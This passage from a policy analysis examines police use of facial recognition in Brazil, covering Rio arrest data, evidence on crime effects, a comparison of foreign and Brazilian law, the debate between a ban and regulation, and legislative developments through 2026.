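Stops based on alerts find a wanted person far more often than patrol stops do. If police used alerts instead of stopping people on a hunch, far fewer innocent people would have to show their documents. But the comparison makes the technology look better than it is, because patrols stop people for many reasons besides looking for fugitives, and the 309 excludes the thousands of people the cameras scan for each person officers stop.

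Police in central Rio served 699 warrants in 2024, the most in the 12-year series, and 248 of them came from facial recognition. The other 451 are well below the annual average of 603 for 2016 to 2019, before the pandemic, so some of the people the cameras caught might have been arrested anyway. The 2024 total exceeds that earlier average by 96 arrests, fewer than the 248 that came from facial recognition. Ferreira and colleagues say that one year is too short for a before-and-after comparison.

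About three-fifths of the 248 warrants were for unpaid child support. Ten were for homicide, three for femicide and 42 for robbery. Enforcing child support is a legitimate aim, but politicians had promoted the cameras as a way to fight violent crime.

The study also found that the cameras identified people faster than police could reach them. Many cameras are near stations and bus stops, where a person can disappear in minutes, and alerts pass through several control rooms before they reach a patrol. Officers' bonuses also depend on targets that do not include serving warrants. Buying more cameras without fixing these problems would mostly increase the number of people who are flagged but not found, which stood at 753.

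### Effects on crime

Studies so far have not found that facial recognition reduces crime, though arresting fugitives could do so by taking offenders off the street or deterring others. Thalita Lima, who coordinates O Panóptico, told Expresso Carioca that its study of Salvador found no significant change in street robbery or crimes against life between 2019 and 2022. She said crime rose in Rio during the 2019 pilot in Copacabana and at the Maracanã.

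Neither result establishes whether the cameras affected crime, because there is no estimate of what would have happened without them. Crime in a city changes for many reasons, and the Salvador period includes the pandemic, when the streets emptied and later filled again. Other factors could explain the rise during the pilot, which lasted a few months, as they could have explained a fall.

A study of Smart Sampa comes closer to providing one. It used difference-in-differences, a standard method for evaluating public policy, which compares the change in places that received a programme with the change over the same period in places that did not:

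effect = (after − before, with cameras) − (after − before, without cameras).

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national recession, cancels out. The method assumes that crime in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the cameras, which is hard to guarantee when a city puts its first cameras where crime is worst. The study found no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a small reduction could be lost in the normal variation of the figures.

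Muggah and Francisco were more hopeful in 2020. They cited a McKinsey study that estimated some data-driven tools could cut crime by up to 40 per cent and deaths by up to 10 per cent, but added that buying the equipment did not guarantee results. Those figures were upper limits for a range of tools, not estimates for facial recognition, and none of the Brazilian studies has found reductions close to that size.

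## The comparison of laws and the recommendations

Brazil had no specific law on facial recognition when Instituto Igarapé began its research, so the institute looked abroad for rules that legislators could learn from. In June 2020, Francisco and colleagues compared the United Kingdom, France and the United States with Brazil. They took five principles that are central to the LGPD and to the other countries' law, and turned them into nine questions about each country's main laws, bills and official guidance:

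- Purpose: how do the rules justify themselves, and do they list permitted or forbidden uses?
- Necessity: what limits do they set, and what operating procedures?
- Transparency: must authorities tell people about the system?
- Security: must authorities protect the data, and how long may they keep it?
- Non-discrimination: do the rules deal with bias, and do they require a study of social impact?

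The comparison therefore covers what the rules contain but hardly addresses whether police follow them. It also leaves out the principle, found in the LGPD, that data must be accurate and up to date. This principle turned out to matter in central Rio in 2024, where errors in the watchlist apparently led to more mistaken stops than false matches did. The institute knew of the principle, because Aguirre and colleagues had reprinted a European rule on accurate police data in 2019.

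### Three foreign models

British police had used facial recognition since 1998 without a law written for it. They relied on existing surveillance and privacy law, codes of practice and strategy papers. This guidance required a force to show that it needed the system for a specific purpose and that nothing less intrusive would work, and to review that justification every year. Low cost or public support was not enough to justify using it. Some forces promised to publish their numbers of alerts, wrong identifications and arrests, and to delete the data behind an alert within 31 days.

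Francisco and colleagues thought that such general guidance would be hard to enforce, and a British court ruling soon supported their view. In August 2020, the court found that South Wales Police lacked clear enough guidelines for using the technology in public places and could have done more to check for discrimination, according to *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House.

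France had no specific law either, but each project had to be authorised separately by a Council of State decree, with a favourable opinion from the data protection authority, CNIL. The government could then learn from each pilot before it wrote permanent rules. Nice tried facial recognition on volunteers at its 2019 carnival, the same season in which Rio's police scanned everyone who passed their cameras in Copacabana. The evidence on France is thin. It comes from a CNIL discussion paper and a parliamentary briefing, and the comparison has no French answers on operating procedures, how long to keep data or social impact studies.

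In the United States, the researchers looked only at places that had banned the technology or were trying to. The typical ban stopped city departments from buying, possessing or using facial recognition, except when officials used it to unlock their own phones. Supporters argued that scanning a crowd treats everyone in it as a suspect. A less strict bill in Massachusetts would have allowed exceptions for authorities that specified the purpose and audited accuracy by gender, race and age.

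| | United Kingdom | France | US places with bans | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Permitted | Permitted project by project | Prohibited | Permitted for lack of a rule |
| Main strength | Long experience of regulating cameras | Learning from each trial | Immediate protection of rights | Room for states to experiment |
| Main weakness | Hard to enforce | Slow | No common standard | No central supervisor |

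Francisco and colleagues identified the strengths and weaknesses in the table. Their summary lists the whole United States as "prohibited", which is misleading because American authorities used the technology widely, as the researchers acknowledged, and at least five of the 12 measures they examined were still bills. They also warned that it was too early to call any of the three approaches a success.

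### Brazilian bills in 2020

Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed the chapter on Brazil, found three federal bills still under consideration. Two of them each covered a single sector. PL 9414/2017 would have used facial recognition to check passengers entitled to transport benefits, and PL 9736/2018 would have had prisons record the faces of people in custody. Data Privacy Brasil classes both uses as authentication. This classification is convincing for transport benefits but less so for prisons, because pictures of people in custody are an obvious source for a future watchlist. Neither bill mentioned rights, transparency or risk.

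The third bill, PL 4612/2019 by the deputy Bibo Nunes, tried to regulate facial recognition in general. It required human supervision, outside monitoring and signs that people would see before a camera captured their faces. It also banned mass surveillance, but defined it as watching the whole population continuously, indiscriminately and with no restriction of place or time. Hardly any real system fits that definition. A city could run cameras day and night on its busiest streets and argue that it had restricted them to certain places.

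The state bills were about identification. The chapter counts 14 of them in five states, although its footnote lists only 12, eight of them from Rio de Janeiro. Many were meant to help find suspects and fugitives, and at least three set no limit on where the cameras could go. Bills in Minas Gerais and Paraná provided for "appropriate measures" if someone misused the system but did not name any. No bill or law in the survey required a social impact assessment, and only one covered how long authorities should keep the data, setting a minimum of 30 days but no maximum.

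Four states had already passed laws. Rio de Janeiro's covered public transport and was the only one to mention individual rights and penalties. The laws in Ceará, Minas Gerais and Alagoas covered football stadiums. Those in Minas Gerais and Alagoas provided for "facial recognition systems" without specifying whether these should check people at the gate or search the stands for wanted people.

Francisco and colleagues considered state experimentation a strength of the Brazilian approach. But experiments are useful only if they differ and somebody records the results, and nearly all of these bills omitted the same safeguards.

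### Police data and the LGPD

The missing safeguards would have mattered less if the general data protection law (LGPD) had covered the police. Article 4 of the LGPD exempts data processing done solely for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation. It calls for a separate law on these activities, which must respect the LGPD's principles. Francisco and colleagues conclude that these principles already apply to police use of facial recognition.

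That conclusion goes further than the text supports. Article 4 sets out what a future law from Congress must contain, but it does not give someone whom police wrongly stop a rule to use against them today. In June 2020 the LGPD was not yet in force even for ordinary data. The argument has become stronger since 2022, when Congress added the protection of personal data to the fundamental rights in the constitution, which bind the police whether or not a separate law exists. But a constitutional right does not settle the details that the separate law was supposed to provide, such as how long police may keep facial data, who may see it and which warrants justify a search.

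### What the institute recommended

The 2020 comparison ends with advice to legislators and public managers. Francisco and colleagues wanted a broad public debate, including the groups most likely to be affected, before any regulation. They recommended technologically neutral rules, since a law covering only facial recognition would soon miss systems that recognise people by body language or heat patterns. They saw the lack of a central supervisor as Brazil's main weakness and suggested that the national data protection authority, ANPD, could fill the role. They also wanted ways to measure the technology's impact and argued that governments should discourage its mass use and consider less risky tools first.

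The proposal for a supervisor is the most useful because it would give somebody the job of applying the others. The other proposals are general, and the comparison does not specify which crimes would justify a search, how large a watchlist may be or how many false matches are too many. A city could therefore hold hearings and publish an impact study but still send armed officers after people who owe child support.

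In their Americas Quarterly essay, Muggah and Francisco also advised developers to test their algorithms for unequal effects by race, income, gender and age, explain how accurate the tools are, and let others audit them in use. They wanted independent specialists to help measure the results. Such an audit could show whether a product makes more mistakes on Black faces, but it would not reveal an outdated or racially unequal watchlist unless the auditors also examined the police data. Muggah and Francisco left room for local bans by accepting that communities may refuse the technology, as San Francisco had.

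*Future Crime* covers software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Its main warning is about a feedback loop in which the software sends officers to a neighbourhood, they discover offences there, and the records of those offences make the software send them back, even if crime is no higher than elsewhere. Aguirre and colleagues advised police to label each incident as reported by a resident or discovered by a patrol, so that analysts could correct for this. The correction is only partial, because the American research they cite found that residents' reports weaken the loop without removing it.

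They also advised police forces to check the quality of their crime data before buying anything, and suggested that smaller forces might gain more from hiring an analyst who could use free mapping software. The same advice applies to small towns considering facial recognition cameras.

Their evidence that prediction works was mixed. They listed 13 programmes, two of which had been tested in randomised trials. The trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no sign of reduced crime. The one in Los Angeles found an average fall of 7.4 per cent, but the founders of the company selling the software ran that trial. Some of the largest reductions, including 40 per cent in parts of La Plata, Argentina, came from programmes with no formal evaluation.

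The institute was developing a crime-forecasting tool for police, which gave it a reason to prefer regulation to prohibition. In 2016 it launched CrimeRadar, a public app that forecast crime in greater Rio, with the data company Via Science. From 2018 it worked with the military police of Santa Catarina on a version for planning patrols. It promised to document the algorithm, to require transparency from any force that used it and to run a randomised trial in 2020. These conditions were stricter than most vendors accepted. The title of the institute's press announcement, *Artificial intelligence can improve policing*, was more confident than the evidence in the paper justified.

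### The case for a ban

The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights") wants Brazil to ban all use of facial recognition in public security. It gave its reasons in a March 2022 open letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022). The signatories include CESeC, which runs O Panóptico, and Data Privacy Brasil, which wrote the 2020 comparison together with Instituto Igarapé. Instituto Igarapé did not sign, but that alone does not mean it opposed the letter.

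Some of the campaign's arguments are about performance. In *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, the campaign's guide for lawyers, Moreira (2022) argues that the systems cost too much and fail too often. Moreira reports that seven of 11 people (64 per cent) police detained through facial recognition at the Maracanã in 2019 had been misidentified. In central Rio in 2024, the software had misidentified 21 per cent of the people officers stopped. Eleven detentions are too few for a firm comparison, but a case for a ban based on error rates will weaken if the software keeps improving.

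Coalizão Direitos na Rede's main argument in the letter is that constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates rights even if the software never makes a mistake. People who know that cameras can identify them may stay away from a protest, and a government could use an accurate system to persecute its opponents more effectively. Better recognition of Black or transgender people would also make them easier to track. For these reasons the campaign rejects a moratorium, which would end once the technology or the rules had improved.

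This argument is strongest against live cameras that scan everyone. It applies less obviously when a detective compares one picture from a robbery with a police database, which the campaign would also prohibit. But these searches can do serious harm too. In 2021 police arrested José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer from Piauí, after the Federal District's identification institute used facial recognition and mistook him for a card fraudster. According to Moreira, he spent three days in custody before the police admitted the error.

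The letter also argues that no technical or legal protection can remove the threat completely. That is true, but it is also true of the methods police would use instead. Moreira's guide calls identifying suspects from photo albums one of the main causes of wrongful convictions. Whether a ban would reduce mistakes overall therefore depends partly on what replaces the cameras.

### The case for regulation

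Caeiro finds many of the arguments for a ban compelling, but she concludes that stronger safeguards are more likely than a ban and better than using the technology without them. She suggests that governments could suspend its use while they write the rules. She interviewed Francisco for the paper, so her agreement with the institute is not entirely independent.

Her proposals are more specific than the institute's. Police could use facial recognition in public places only for serious crimes or threats to life, normally with permission from a judge or another outside body, and could not run live recognition routinely. They would have to publish performance data, and people wrongly identified could seek redress. These rules would be much closer to a ban than to current practice, because they would stop most of what Rio's cameras did in 2024. Most of the warrants the cameras helped to serve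 that year were for unpaid child support.

The weak point is enforcement, and Caeiro provides the best evidence against her position. Brazil's 1996 wiretapping law won praise for meeting international standards, yet courts granted permits easily. She cites 21,925 authorised phone taps during the protests over the 2014 World Cup. A requirement for judicial permission could likewise become a formality. The British and American rules the institute studied also came from countries with better-resourced regulators. Caeiro warns Latin American governments against copying foreign laws without considering whether they can enforce them.

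A ban is easier to check than detailed safeguards, though weak institutions might fail to enforce either. To check a ban, an inspector would only need to establish whether a camera system has facial recognition software. Checking safeguards would require the watchlist, the match threshold, the court orders and the record of alerts, much of which Brazilian police do not publish.

Caeiro reports an objection from European Digital Rights, an association of civil and human rights organisations, that safeguards would only make some degree of mass surveillance normal. Comparing some safeguards with none does not answer this objection either. The question remains open in Brazil because the technology has spread without a national ban or a national law on its use. In practice, delay has favoured the police forces and companies that wanted to expand.

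### The advice and the events of 2025 and 2026

The central supervisor that the institute wanted now exists for some public uses. By early August 2026, ANPD had ordered Paraná's state schools to stop taking attendance by facial recognition. The project covered about a million students in 2,136 schools, according to SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026). Teachers photographed their classes with an app that sent the pictures to cloud servers for comparison. The system could have kept a student's biometric data for 14 years.

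ANPD found the technology unnecessary and disproportionate because teachers had less intrusive ways to take attendance. It also found that the law behind the project lacked an adequate rule for such sensitive data, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Agência suspende uso de reconhecimento facial para chamadas escolares no Paraná* (2026). ANPD's reasoning is close to the necessity test in the 2020 comparison, which noted that France already prohibited using facial recognition to control children's access to school. The order does not settle whether police cameras are legal, because the law ANPD applied largely exempts public security.

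The federal government has so far relied on instruments weaker than legislation to regulate the police. Justice Ministry Ordinance 961 of June 2025 set guidelines for the use of information technology, including AI, in criminal investigation and intelligence. The ordinance is not the separate law that Article 4 of the LGPD calls for, and a minister can change it without a vote in Congress.

A bill specifically on facial recognition cameras, PL 1828/23, reached the Chamber of Deputies' plenary agenda in July 2026. The version described in Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* would allow the cameras in stations, trains, streets and public buildings. It provides for human intervention, transparency and data security, and bans "massive surveillance". Its most precise limits apply to searches for missing people, which would need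 a formal request, a fixed period and an auditable record. If the ban on massive surveillance is as narrow as the one in the 2019 bill, the law would mostly legalise what cities already do.

The broader AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is closer to the institute's preference for rules that do not depend on one technology. The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 prohibits live remote biometric identification in public places, with several exceptions. One allows police to use it to serve arrest warrants, which is their main use of the cameras now. This exception is not limited to serious crimes, so it is far more permissive than Caeiro's proposal. Similarities between the bill and the institute's advice are also not evidence that the institute influenced it, because European legislators and other Brazilian organisations were discussing many of the same ideas.

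The Chamber has been slow to act on the Senate's text. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* noted that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, was still drafting his report. By July the Chamber had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that deputies were still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it.
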